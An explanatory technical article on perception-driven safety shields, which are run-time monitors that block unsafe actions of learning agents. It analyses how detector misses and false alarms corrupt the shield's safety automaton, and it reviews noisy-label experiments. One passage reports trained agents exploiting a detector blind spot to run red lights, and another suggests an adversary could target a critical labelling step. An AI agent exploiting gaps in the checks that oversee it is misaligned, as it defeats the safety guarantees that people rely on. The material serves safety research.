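# Missed detections and false alarms in perception-driven shields

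## What is a perception-driven shield, and how can its detector be wrong?

A shield is a component that checks an agent's proposed actions at run time and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The agent may be a robot, a drone or any program that learns by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. Such an agent can perform very well without any guarantee that it will avoid a particular disaster. A shield provides that guarantee by enforcing a safety rule whatever the agent has learned. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule and a model of how the world responds to actions. Researchers first built shields for reactive systems (hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs), and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

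Every safety rule refers to facts about the world, e.g. that there is a spill on the floor. In a simulation, the program can look these facts up. A machine in a real building has to infer them from a camera or some other sensor, usually with a neural network, and neural networks make mistakes. A perception-driven shield gets some of its facts this way. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this condition imperfect perception. In their example, a neural network uses camera images to estimate where an aircraft is on a taxiway, and the controller steers according to the estimate. They note that earlier shielding methods either assumed perfect perception or needed a mathematical model of how the images arise and how the network processes them.

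### A rule for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot works in a laboratory building with a depot, a corridor, a washing bay and a clean room. After crossing a spill, it must not enter the clean room until it has washed its wheels. The robot always knows its exact location, and spills occur only in the corridor.

The usual model for such an agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the robot, a state includes its location, where the spills are, and whether the bay has just washed its wheels.

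A labelling function, L, connects the model to the rule by mapping each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. The robot's rule needs three propositions: "spill", "washed" and "clean room". "Spill" is a hazard proposition, because the rule becomes stricter when it is true. "Washed" is a permission proposition, because the rule relaxes when it is true. "Clean room" depends only on the robot's location, so no detector can get it wrong.

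The rule also depends on history. Whether the robot may enter the clean room depends on whether it crossed a spill earlier, which its position at the door does not show. A safety automaton tracks the relevant history. It is a finite-state machine with a starting state, a set of safe states, and a transition function δ that maps the current automaton state and the newest label to the next automaton state. A run of the system obeys the rule if and only if the automaton never leaves its safe states.

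The robot's automaton has three states, *clean*, *contaminated* and *violated*, and starts in *clean*. From there the label "spill" takes it to *contaminated*, and any other label leaves it in *clean*. From *contaminated*, "washed" takes it back to *clean*, "clean room" takes it to *violated*, and anything else (further spills included) changes nothing. *Violated* is the rejecting state, and no label leads out of it. A correct trip looks like this:

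| Step | Location | True label | Automaton state after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | depot | none | *clean* |
| 1 | corridor | "spill" | *contaminated* |
| 2 | corridor, further on | none | *contaminated* |
| 3 | washing bay | "washed" | *clean* |
| 4 | clean room | "clean room" | *clean* |

Had the robot skipped the bay and driven straight in at step 3, the automaton would have gone to *violated* and stayed there.

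Such a rule is often first written as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "next" and "until", and software then translates the formula into an automaton. The translation can require a lot of computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture by Alechina and Logan, gives the size of the automaton as double exponential in the size of the formula, though three states are enough for the robot.

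### From the automaton to the shield

An MDP state does not show whether the robot is contaminated, and an automaton state does not show where the robot is. Shield designers therefore combine the two in a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a world state s and an automaton state q. Each time the world moves to a new state, the automaton part follows from the new label:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, L(s_t))

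*RECREG* (2026), a paper on recovery-based shielding, uses this same update. It points out that the automaton is deterministic and so leaves the probabilities of paths unchanged, which means that all the randomness in the product comes from the world.

Some product states are already violations, and from others a violation is unavoidable. To find the rest, designers work backwards. They start with every product state whose automaton part is safe and remove each state in which no action is certain to keep the agent inside the set. Since this may leave other states without such an action, they repeat the pass until it removes nothing more. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) states that the computation takes time linear in the size of the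 graph.

Alechina and Logan give a small example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 is unsafe, and two actions, "stay" and "go". In state 1, the environment can move the agent to state 2 whichever action it takes, so the first pass removes state 1. State 0 remains because "stay" keeps the agent there. The winning region is therefore state 0 alone, where "stay" is the only safe action.

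The shield permits only the actions that are certain to stay inside W:

allowed(s, q) = { a : (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) ∈ W for every s′ that can follow s under a }

The shield can give the agent this list before the agent chooses an action, or it can let the agent choose first and replace any action that is not on the list.

The delivery robot can always stand still without breaking the rule, so the passes remove no states, and W contains every product state except the violated ones. The shield only has to remove the action "enter" when the robot is at the clean-room door and the automaton is in *contaminated*. If the last stretch before the door were a ramp on which the robot might roll forward, the shield would have to intervene earlier and keep a contaminated robot off the ramp. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this early intervention with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in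 at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, so their shield forbids opening it at any level above 93 litres.

### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have two properties. Safety, which they also call correctness, means that every sequence of labels and actions the shielded agent can produce satisfies the automaton, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Minimum interference means that the shield restricts the agent only as much as safety requires. It blocks an action only if, in at least one world consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action would lead to a violation with nonzero probability, no matter what the agent did afterwards.

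In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) qualify the guarantee, saying that the agent's decisions are safe "within the assumed model". They also prove that a shield cannot guarantee both safety and minimum interference once the rule tolerates some probability of violation. In their counterexample, the limit is 0.5 and the world splits into two branches, each with one risky action. A policy that takes one of the risks stays within the limit, but a policy that takes both reaches the bad state for certain. A shield that lets both one-risk policies through unchanged must also let through the policy that combines them. The guarantee of both properties therefore holds only for absolute safety, which is hard to claim for a machine whose sensors sometimes err.

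Both of Alshiekh and colleagues' proofs also depend on correct labels. Their function f gives each MDP state its true label, and the safety proof holds only if the shield's copy of the automaton matches the real history at every step. If a camera and a network replace f, the copy can stop matching, and the shield then enforces the rule on the wrong history. The guarantee of minimum interference also fails, since a false report of a spill makes the shield block a safe action. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

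The original construction arguably makes this worse by treating any state in which the world has departed from the model as won. Alshiekh and colleagues reason that the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". Once a detector supplies the labels, a single impossible label, such as "washed" in the depot, would count as a departure, and this shield would permit everything from then on.

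### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a technical meaning that predates shields. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one under which some bad thing does not happen, and a liveness property as one under which a good thing eventually does. The clean-room rule is a safety property, while the requirement that the robot eventually deliver its parcel is a liveness property.

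Formally, safety and liveness properties differ in whether a finite run can violate them. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo the violation, so an automaton with a rejecting state can monitor the property. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because the required event may still happen. For example, a robot that must eventually make a delivery has not violated that requirement even after a week in the depot. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, and Könighofer and colleagues classify "reach the target within 30 minutes" as one.

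The robot's rule combines safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. Strictly, "stay out until washed" also requires that the robot eventually be washed. The three-state automaton enforces only the safety part, which a contaminated robot satisfies even if it stays outside the clean room forever.

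A safety guarantee therefore doesn't rule out needless blocking. According to the programming newsletter Computer Things, a system that "just sits there and does nothing" satisfies all safety properties. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield "cannot deadlock", but this doesn't rule out needless blocking either, because it means only that some action always remains available, and that action may be standing still.

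### The detector and its two errors

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) define a perfect-perception shield as a map from the true state to a set of allowed actions. An imperfect-perception shield has only the history of past actions and detector outputs, which it maps to a set of allowed actions. Scarbro and Mangal represent everything between the scene and the output (lighting, camera, network) with one quantity, Z(o | s), the probability that the perception system outputs o when the true state is s.

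The robot might have a camera that photographs the floor under its wheels and a network that scores each picture from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more the floor looks wet. The shield treats "spill" as true when the score is above a detection threshold and as false otherwise. It therefore uses an approximation of the true labelling function. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) draws the same distinction for reward machines, which are automata that give out rewards instead of enforcing a rule. In that paper, a ground-truth labelling function defines the task, but the agent can query only an "abstraction model" of it.

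Each report falls into one of four cells:

| | Spill present | No spill |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports "spill"** | hit (true positive, TP) | false alarm (false positive, FP) |
| **Detector reports no spill** | missed detection (false negative, FN) | correct rejection (true negative, TN) |

From the counts in the cells come four rates:

- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of real spills that the detector misses
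- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of dry floors that it reports as spills
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), which equals 1 minus the miss rate
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right

When a proposition marks a hazard, a missed detection makes the rule too loose and a false alarm makes it too strict. The effects are reversed when the proposition marks a permission, such as "washed".

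Precision behaves differently from the other three, because it depends on how common spills are. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a case in which an agent looks for coffee machines on a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain one. The sensor detects a machine that is there with probability 0.99 and stays silent at an empty cell with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a machine is present when the sensor fires is

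(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the alarms from a "99 per cent" sensor are false, because far more cells are empty than contain a machine. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, leaving a probability of only about 0.0002 that a machine is there. Hazards also tend to be rare, so a shield may often react to hazards that do not exist, even when its detector has an excellent accuracy rating.

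Precision measured in one building may therefore not hold in another with fewer spills, even if the network's miss and false-alarm rates are the same in both. Similarly, Scarbro and Mangal build on the per-state probabilities Z(o | s) because a new control policy changes which states the agent visits but not the probability of output o in state s. New surroundings can change that probability too, and then the measured miss and false-alarm rates no longer apply.

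Now consider the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot crosses 1,000 patches of corridor floor and that 20 of them have spills. One and the same network might produce these results:

| Threshold | Spills missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 147 | 5% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49 | 10% | 5% | 27% |
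| 0.8 | 6 | 10 | 30% | 1% | 58% |

Each row is an operating point, i.e. the pair of miss rate and false-alarm rate that a given threshold produces. The trade between the two columns is a matter of arithmetic. For a threshold t,

miss rate = P(score ≤ t | spill)
false-alarm rate = P(score > t | no spill)

Raising t can only change a picture's label from "spill" to "no spill". This removes a false alarm if the floor is dry and creates a miss if the spill is real. Lowering t does the opposite. Moving t can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other only if the scores it crosses all come from dry floors or all come from spills. With real cameras, the two sets of scores overlap, and a glossy dry tile can easily score higher than a thin film of clear water. How far to move t depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the scores alone aren't enough to decide.

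A better detector can lower both error rates at once because it changes the scores themselves. More training data or a second camera, for example, may move the scores of wet and dry floors further apart. Suppose the improved network misses 1 of 20 spills and raises 10 false alarms on the 980 dry patches. The old network can't match both numbers at any threshold, because getting down to 10 false alarms would require a threshold above 0.5, where it misses at least 2 spills.

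## What does a wrong label do to the safety automaton?

Miss rates and false-alarm rates measure how often a detector mislabels an image. The harm a wrong label does depends on which state the automaton enters as a result, because the shield uses that state to determine which actions to permit. On the delivery robot, a detector can miss or falsely report either the hazard proposition "spill" or the permission proposition "washed", so four errors are possible.

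### The four errors on the robot's trip

Let q be the true automaton state, which correct labels would produce, and let q̂ be the state of the shield's copy, which runs on the detector's reports. Suppose each trip contains exactly one wrong label.

On one trip the robot crosses a spill, but the network scores the picture below the threshold. The true state becomes *contaminated* while the copy stays in *clean*. At the clean-room door, the shield allows "enter" because that action is permitted in *clean*. The robot drives in with dirty wheels, and the true state becomes *violated*. The label "clean room" leaves the copy in *clean*, so the shield's log shows a correct trip.

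On another trip the floor is dry, but a glossy tile scores above the threshold. The copy moves to *contaminated* while the true state remains *clean*. At the door, the shield therefore removes "enter" although entering would be safe.

The remaining errors happen in the washing bay. If the bay has run out of water but its sensor reports "washed", the copy returns to *clean* while the wheels are still dirty, and the robot may enter just as it could after a missed spill. If the bay washes the wheels but the sensor fails to report it, the copy stays in *contaminated* and the shield keeps a clean robot outside.

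| Error | True state at the door | Shield's copy | "Enter" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed "spill" | *contaminated* | *clean* | permitted | violation if the robot enters |
| false "spill" | *clean* | *contaminated* | blocked | needless blocking |
| false "washed" | *contaminated* | *clean* | permitted | violation if the robot enters |
| missed "washed" | *clean* | *contaminated* | blocked | needless blocking |

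For "spill", misses cause violations and false alarms cause blocking, as people often say of detection errors in general. For "washed", the effects are reversed. An engineer who lowers every detection threshold to be safe will therefore catch more spills, but will also make the shield accept more washes that never took place.

Logicians can read the role of a proposition off the formula. In temporal logic the robot's rule is

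G( spill → ( ¬clean room W washed ) )

where G means "always" and W means "until, or else for ever". The arrow hides a negation, because "if spill, then stay out" is the same as "no spill, or stay out". So "spill" stands under one negation and "washed" under none. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) calls this the polarity of a proposition and derives it from the number of negations above the proposition in the formula. An even number gives positive polarity, which is what permission propositions have, and an odd number gives negative polarity, which is what hazard propositions have. The paper proves that a "more true" trace, such as one with extra propositions of positive polarity, never shows a violation earlier than the original trace does. Extra "washed" labels can therefore hide or delay a violation but cannot bring one forward. Dropped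 "spill" labels have the same effect, since removing a proposition that stands under a negation also makes the formula easier to satisfy.

Polarity does not always determine the effect of a wrong label, because some propositions occur in a rule with both polarities. Suppose the robot must take the goods lift when it carries chemicals and the passenger lift when it does not. If the detector misses the chemicals, the shield permits the passenger lift, which endangers people, and blocks the goods lift, which obstructs the robot. A false report of chemicals has the same effect with the lifts swapped.

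A rule that covers all these cases compares two sets of actions, the set the shield permits and the set it would have permitted with correct labels:

- If allowed(s, q̂) contains an action that allowed(s, q) lacks, the wrong label has enlarged the set, and a violation is possible.
- If allowed(s, q̂) lacks an action that allowed(s, q) contains, the wrong label has shrunk the set, and the shield over-blocks.

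Both can be true at once, as with the lifts, and if neither is true, the error has no effect at that step. The comparison requires only a shield defined on true states, so it also covers shields built without an automaton. Scarbro and Mangal list several ways to build one, including reachability analysis and barrier certificates (functions that prove a system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones).

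Lost labels follow the same pattern. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats a stream with gaps as complete may miss a violation or report one that never happened. For the robot, losing "spill" leads to a missed violation and losing "washed" leads to a false alarm.

### How long an error lasts

Some rules need no memory. If the rule were only "do not drive onto a spill", the shield would judge each patch of floor by its own picture. A false alarm would block one move but would not affect how the shield judged the next picture.

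The clean-room rule does need memory. With the detector's labels L̂ in place of the true ones, the automaton's update becomes

q̂_t = δ(q̂_{t−1}, L̂(s_t))

Once q̂ is wrong, a correct label at the next step may not correct it, because δ is applied to the wrong state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* makes the same point about reward machines. When an agent tracks a single automaton state from noisy labels, an error in one estimate propagates to all later ones.

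The copy recovers only when a correct label sends the true state and the wrong state to the same state, i.e. when δ(q̂, label) = δ(q, label). Until the robot breaks the rule, two labels do this. "Washed" takes both *clean* and *contaminated* to *clean*, and "spill" takes both to *contaminated*. An empty label leaves each state unchanged, so the copy stays wrong no matter how many correct pictures of dry floor follow.

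The robot is also more likely to repair a mismatch caused by a false spill than one caused by a missed spill. After a false spill, the closed door gives the robot a reason to visit the bay, where a reported wash corrects the shield's record. After a missed spill, the robot has no such reason because the shield has recorded its wheels as clean. The mismatch then lasts until the robot crosses another spill that the camera detects or washes for some other reason. An operator could limit how long it lasts by scheduling washes regardless of the shield's record.

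Some errors are permanent. Suppose the building had no washing bay and the rule barred a contaminated robot from the clean room for good. No label would lead from *contaminated* back to *clean*, so one false spill label would shut the robot out forever. The rejecting state is absorbing, meaning that the copy can never leave it. If a false label sent the copy there, the shield would have no permitted action left, which is one way to reach a stuck state.

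### What many looks add up to

Persistence makes small error rates matter far more than they seem to. Suppose the camera raises a false alarm on 1% of dry patches, and the robot takes 200 looks at dry floor between washes. If the looks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

So on 87% of such journeys, the shield wrongly marks the robot as contaminated at some point. The probability reaches 50% after only 69 looks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probability over 200 looks falls to about 18%. Reducing it to 5% would require a rate of no more than about one false alarm in 3,900 looks.

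Under a memoryless rule, a 1% false-alarm rate makes the shield wrong on 2 of the 200 steps on average. With the automaton, each false alarm leaves the robot wrongly marked until the next wash. If there is no wash during the 200 steps, the expected number of wrongly marked steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t for t from 1 to 200, which is about 114, or 57% of the steps.

False permissions accumulate in the same way, but they cause danger instead of delay. If the shield accepted "washed" anywhere in the building, and the sensor gave a false "washed" on 1% of steps, a contaminated robot that drove 200 steps would have an 87% chance of losing its *contaminated* mark. The designer can easily reduce this risk. The robot always knows its location, so the shield can ignore "washed" outside the bay and use only the few readings taken inside it.

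Independence is a strong assumption, however. A glossy tile that fools the network once will probably fool it again from a metre further on. Take an extreme case in which the 200 looks consist of 20 pictures of each of 10 tiles, and all 20 pictures of a tile get the same answer. The average number of false alarms is still 2, but they come in batches of 20, and the probability of at least one is only 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Correlation therefore spares most journeys. On the unlucky route, though, washing brings little relief, because the robot will meet the same tile again on its next trip. (For missed detections, correlation between repeated looks at one hazard works against safety.)

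### Errors that change nothing

Many wrong labels are harmless. If the robot is already contaminated, a second spill does not change the automaton's state, so missing a spill or reporting a false one has no effect. A false "washed" label also has no effect if the robot's wheels are clean. Even when q̂ is wrong, the permitted actions in the corridor are the same in *clean* and *contaminated*. The mismatch matters only at the clean-room door, so it has no effect if the robot returns to the depot instead.

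*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes this distinction explicit, separating ordinary detection errors from those that change whether a situation counts as dangerous. A "safety-critic miss" (usually written "safety-critical") is a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as non-dangerous, and a "safety-critic ghost" is a non-dangerous situation that it classifies as dangerous. Both definitions apply to the situation as a whole. A false negative about a single object usually causes the miss and a false positive usually causes the ghost, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a badly wrong measurement can cause either.

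One of their examples shows how a small measurement error can greatly change what a car must do. The car is travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. It must start braking at 3 metres per second squared at once if the vehicle is in its lane and there is no time to change lanes, but it need not brake hard if the vehicle is on the roadside. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, so an error of less than 3.5% of the distance to the vehicle could confuse them. Their examples of harmless errors include misreading a traffic light for left turns when the car is going straight on, and missing a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead for a tenth of a second.

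They accordingly judge the comfort of a ride by the actions that follow from the sensing. Let Q(s, a) be the quality of action a in situation s, π(s) the action the car would choose if it sensed s correctly, and π(ŝ) the action it chooses from what it actually sensed. The sensing is good enough if

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is here a small tolerated failure rate. A wrong label that leaves the chosen action as good as before costs nothing on this measure. For safety, they aim at fewer than one safety-critical mistake in a billion hours, and they count ghosts as well as misses. A ghost can itself be dangerous if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car close behind. The robot at the clean-room door can simply wait, so for it the shrunken set costs time but not safety. A shield for a fast vehicle cannot rely on that, because the action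 it falls back on may carry a risk of its own.

Whether a rule tolerates an error also depends on the kind of error. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study monitors that receive observations through an unreliable channel. They give the example of the Mars Science Laboratory, whose messages sometimes arrive out of order. They model four basic faults, in which the channel corrupts an observation, loses one, repeats one or swaps two neighbouring ones, and ask which properties are immune to each fault. The clean-room rule is immune to repetition, because processing the same label twice in a row leaves the automaton in the same state as processing it once. It is not immune to the other three. Corruption or loss can erase a "spill" label. A swap can be just as harmful, because if the robot washes and then crosses a spill, but the labels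 arrive in reverse order, the copy ends in *clean* and the shield opens the door to a contaminated robot.

### What experiments with reward machines have measured

Most measurements of how noisy labels affect automata come from reward machines, where a wrong state reduces the agent's reward rather than its safety. They are indirect evidence about safety automata, but in both cases a labelling function feeds an automaton and the agent acts on the automaton's state.

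Nodari and Cerutti (2023) ran an early test in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents in each of two small grid worlds with perfect labels and correct, hand-written reward machines. Then they added noise to the labels and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps. The noise level was the probability, at each step, that the program removed one randomly chosen event from the label or replaced it with a different random event. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, the agent reads a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, indicating which object to fetch from which room.

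| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

These losses are smaller than they would be if every wrong label had a lasting effect. A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps. At 10% noise, nearly 98% of episodes of that length contain at least one wrong label, yet 84% of episodes succeed. Most of the wrong labels must have had no effect that mattered, or later labels must have corrected their effects.

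In CookieWorld every failed agent ran out of time, but in SymbolWorld every failed agent fetched the wrong object, about as quickly as a successful agent fetched the right one. Nodari and Cerutti trace the SymbolWorld failures to the step when the agent first reads the symbol. If noise alters the label then, the automaton enters the branch for another task, and the agent will fail even if every later label is correct. Such failures were rare because random noise seldom alters the label at exactly that step. An adversary could target that step, and a camera that always misreads one particular symbol would cause the error whenever that symbol appeared.

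The study is a limited guide to shields because its agents were trained without noise. Most of the tampering also replaced one event with another, which is a miss and a false alarm at once, so the success rates cannot be used to tell which kind of error caused the harm.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* used trained classifiers instead of artificial noise, and the agents learned with the classifiers' errors present. In its Traffic Light task, an agent drives down a road to collect a package and bring it home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. The camera faces forwards, so an agent that reverses through the intersection cannot see the light. Because the light is red less than half the time, "no violation" is the most probable label, and a tracker that keeps only the most probable label never records a violation. Agents trained with this tracker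 often reversed through the intersection, including on red. Training led them to exploit this missed hazard rather than meet it by chance. An agent that learns behind a perception-driven shield could pick up the same habit if a blind spot in the detector offers a shortcut.

The paper's Kitchen task produced a false permission. An agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house, and each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3. The agent cannot tell from outside the kitchen which chores are done. One tracking method updated its belief (a probability distribution over the automaton states) at every step as if each step brought independent evidence, so its estimated probability that a given chore had been done grew as 1 − (2/3)^t, which passes 98% after ten steps. Agents that used this method wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores. The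 error came entirely from the assumption of independence, since the estimate of 1/3 was right at every step.

Parac and colleagues report the most extensive measurements. Their noisy labelling function gives each proposition a probability instead of declaring it true or false. After the coffee sensor fires, for example, the label might be "coffee machine: 0.65, office: 0.0001". They compute these probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to each binary sensor's miss and false-alarm rates, as in the earlier coffee-machine calculation. They also assume that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor, so the probability of a complete label is a product with one factor per proposition. The agent then carries a probability distribution over the automaton states from one step to the next.

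They tested three levels of sensor confidence, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a detection is right. Even the lowest level assumes an accurate sensor. On the grid with 2 coffee machines in 108 cells, and with equal miss and false-alarm rates, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time at each cell. The 20% noise in Nodari and Cerutti's experiment is a different quantity, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

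In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. An older method that learns a reward machine but treats every sensor report as correct did well on the office tasks without noise and much worse with it. Under noise, it failed to converge on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. The new method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine, but it allows for wrong labels and tracks a belief. It solved all three office tasks, though at a confidence of 0.8 its results on the hardest one fell because of one difficult set of maps.

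Two further experiments show errors building up over time. In one, Parac and colleagues made all three relevant sensors noisy in a task where the agent fetches coffee and takes it to the office. Prob-IRM outperformed agents that had the correct, hand-written reward machine. With the correct machine, every step carried a small probability of a false jump to the "task complete" state. These probabilities added up, so the episode could end before the agent had delivered anything. With Prob-IRM's learned machine, this probability built up more slowly. A correct automaton is therefore not always the best one to run on unreliable labels. This is a difficulty for shields, because their guarantee refers to the correct automaton.

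In the other experiment, they lengthened the list of places to visit and kept all agents at a confidence of 0.8. Performance was high for lists of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. They explain the drop by the probability of an error-free successful run, which shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all detections are right 51% of the time for three places and 33% of the time for five.

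They also replaced the artificial sensors with simple trained classifiers, whose quality varied by proposition. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The coffee classifier averaged 0.94, while the classifier for the cells the agent had to avoid, the task's only hazard, was the worst of the eight at 0.59. Both Prob-IRM and the agents with the correct machine ended below the best possible performance.

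The belief update's independence assumption remains a weakness. In a worked example, an agent stands still at a possible coffee machine while the sensor repeats its report. The agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical impact in their experiments. The same inflation could be more serious for a shield. If the repeated report were "washed", standing still in the bay would be enough to open the clean-room door.

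## When does a missed detection become a violation?

A detector usually observes a hazard more than once, so a later observation can correct a missed detection. The miss becomes a violation only if it lasts until the agent can no longer avoid or undo the unsafe action.

The delivery robot's camera photographs the floor under the wheels, so its last chance to detect a spill comes just before the wheels leave it. One picture labelled "spill" is enough. If no picture gets that label, the robot cannot discover the error later on the route, although the violation happens only when it reaches the clean-room door.

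For a car, the deadline depends on braking. Suppose its detector can recognise a stopped vehicle from a distance D and takes a picture every τ seconds. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The number of looks before it must start braking is therefore about

n = (D − v²/2a) / (vτ)

With a range of 100 metres, braking at 5 metres per second squared and ten pictures a second (invented figures), the results are:

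| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance left for looking | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 90 m | 90 |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | 30 |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 10 m | 3 |

Tripling the speed cuts the number of detection attempts by a factor of 30, because the car travels faster and needs more distance to stop.

Many systems also have a tracker, a program that lists objects from frame to frame and keeps each one on the list for a while after the detector loses it. In a stopped-car scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses then lead to a crash. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video, fills in at most two missed frames in a row because the error in the estimated position grows with each missed frame. Such a tracker helps only with objects that the detector has already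 found.

Most errors never come near such a deadline. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid it. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors, including false detections, fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They caution that such scores cannot replace tests in which the car reacts to what it detects.

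### Independent misses and shared causes

Suppose a detector misses a hazard on 10% of looks and gets three looks before the deadline. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If a single cause, such as glare on the floor, spoils either every look or none, the probability is still 10%. One detector is therefore a hundred times more dangerous than the other, even though both have the same miss rate on a set of test pictures.

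Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. Let c be the probability that a shared cause hides the hazard from every look, and let r be the miss rate of each look when there is no such cause. The probability that n looks all fail is then

c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

If c is 1%, r has to be about 9.1% to keep the overall miss rate at 10%. Three looks then fail together with probability 1.07%, more than ten times what it would be if the misses were independent. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of individual misses but 93% of the cases in which all three looks fail. Extra looks don't help much, because they can't bring the probability below 1%.

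The same calculation for two looks, with miss rate m and correlation ρ between the misses, gives

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

For rare errors, the second term dominates even when the correlation is tiny. With a miss rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.01, two looks fail together about eleven times as often as they would if independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that redundant detectors bring roughly the benefit of independence only if the correlation between their failures is as small as the failure rate.

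### Evidence that misses come in runs

The evidence, which is mostly indirect, suggests that misses in consecutive frames are not independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call detections at nearby moments "highly correlated". In one example, a laser-based detector misses a car for three frames in a row, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. If a tracker initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence and treats the misses as independent, with a miss rate of 5%, that probability falls to 11% after the three frames. If the tracker allows for periods in which the car is undetectable, the probability is still 87.5%. A shield that used the first tracker would therefore give little weight to a car that was still there.

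However, allowing for persistent misses improved their tracker only slightly. Its score, which combines misses, false detections and confused identities, rose from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that few unexplained misses remained with the strong detector because the tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others.

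Occlusion can cause a detector to miss the same object in many consecutive frames. In *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) measured a pedestrian detector on street videos. It found a given pedestrian with an average probability of only 0.529, and the probability depended on how much of the person was visible. They did not measure correlation over time, but a pedestrian standing behind someone else is likely to stay hidden for many frames.

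A detector can also miss objects more often in some parts of an image than in others. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested this by inserting artificial objects at random places on the road in street photographs. The detector's misses clustered in particular regions, which differed from scene to scene. This could be a problem for a moving vehicle, since an obstacle on a collision course stays in nearly the same direction as the vehicle approaches and so could remain in a region where the detector misses it.

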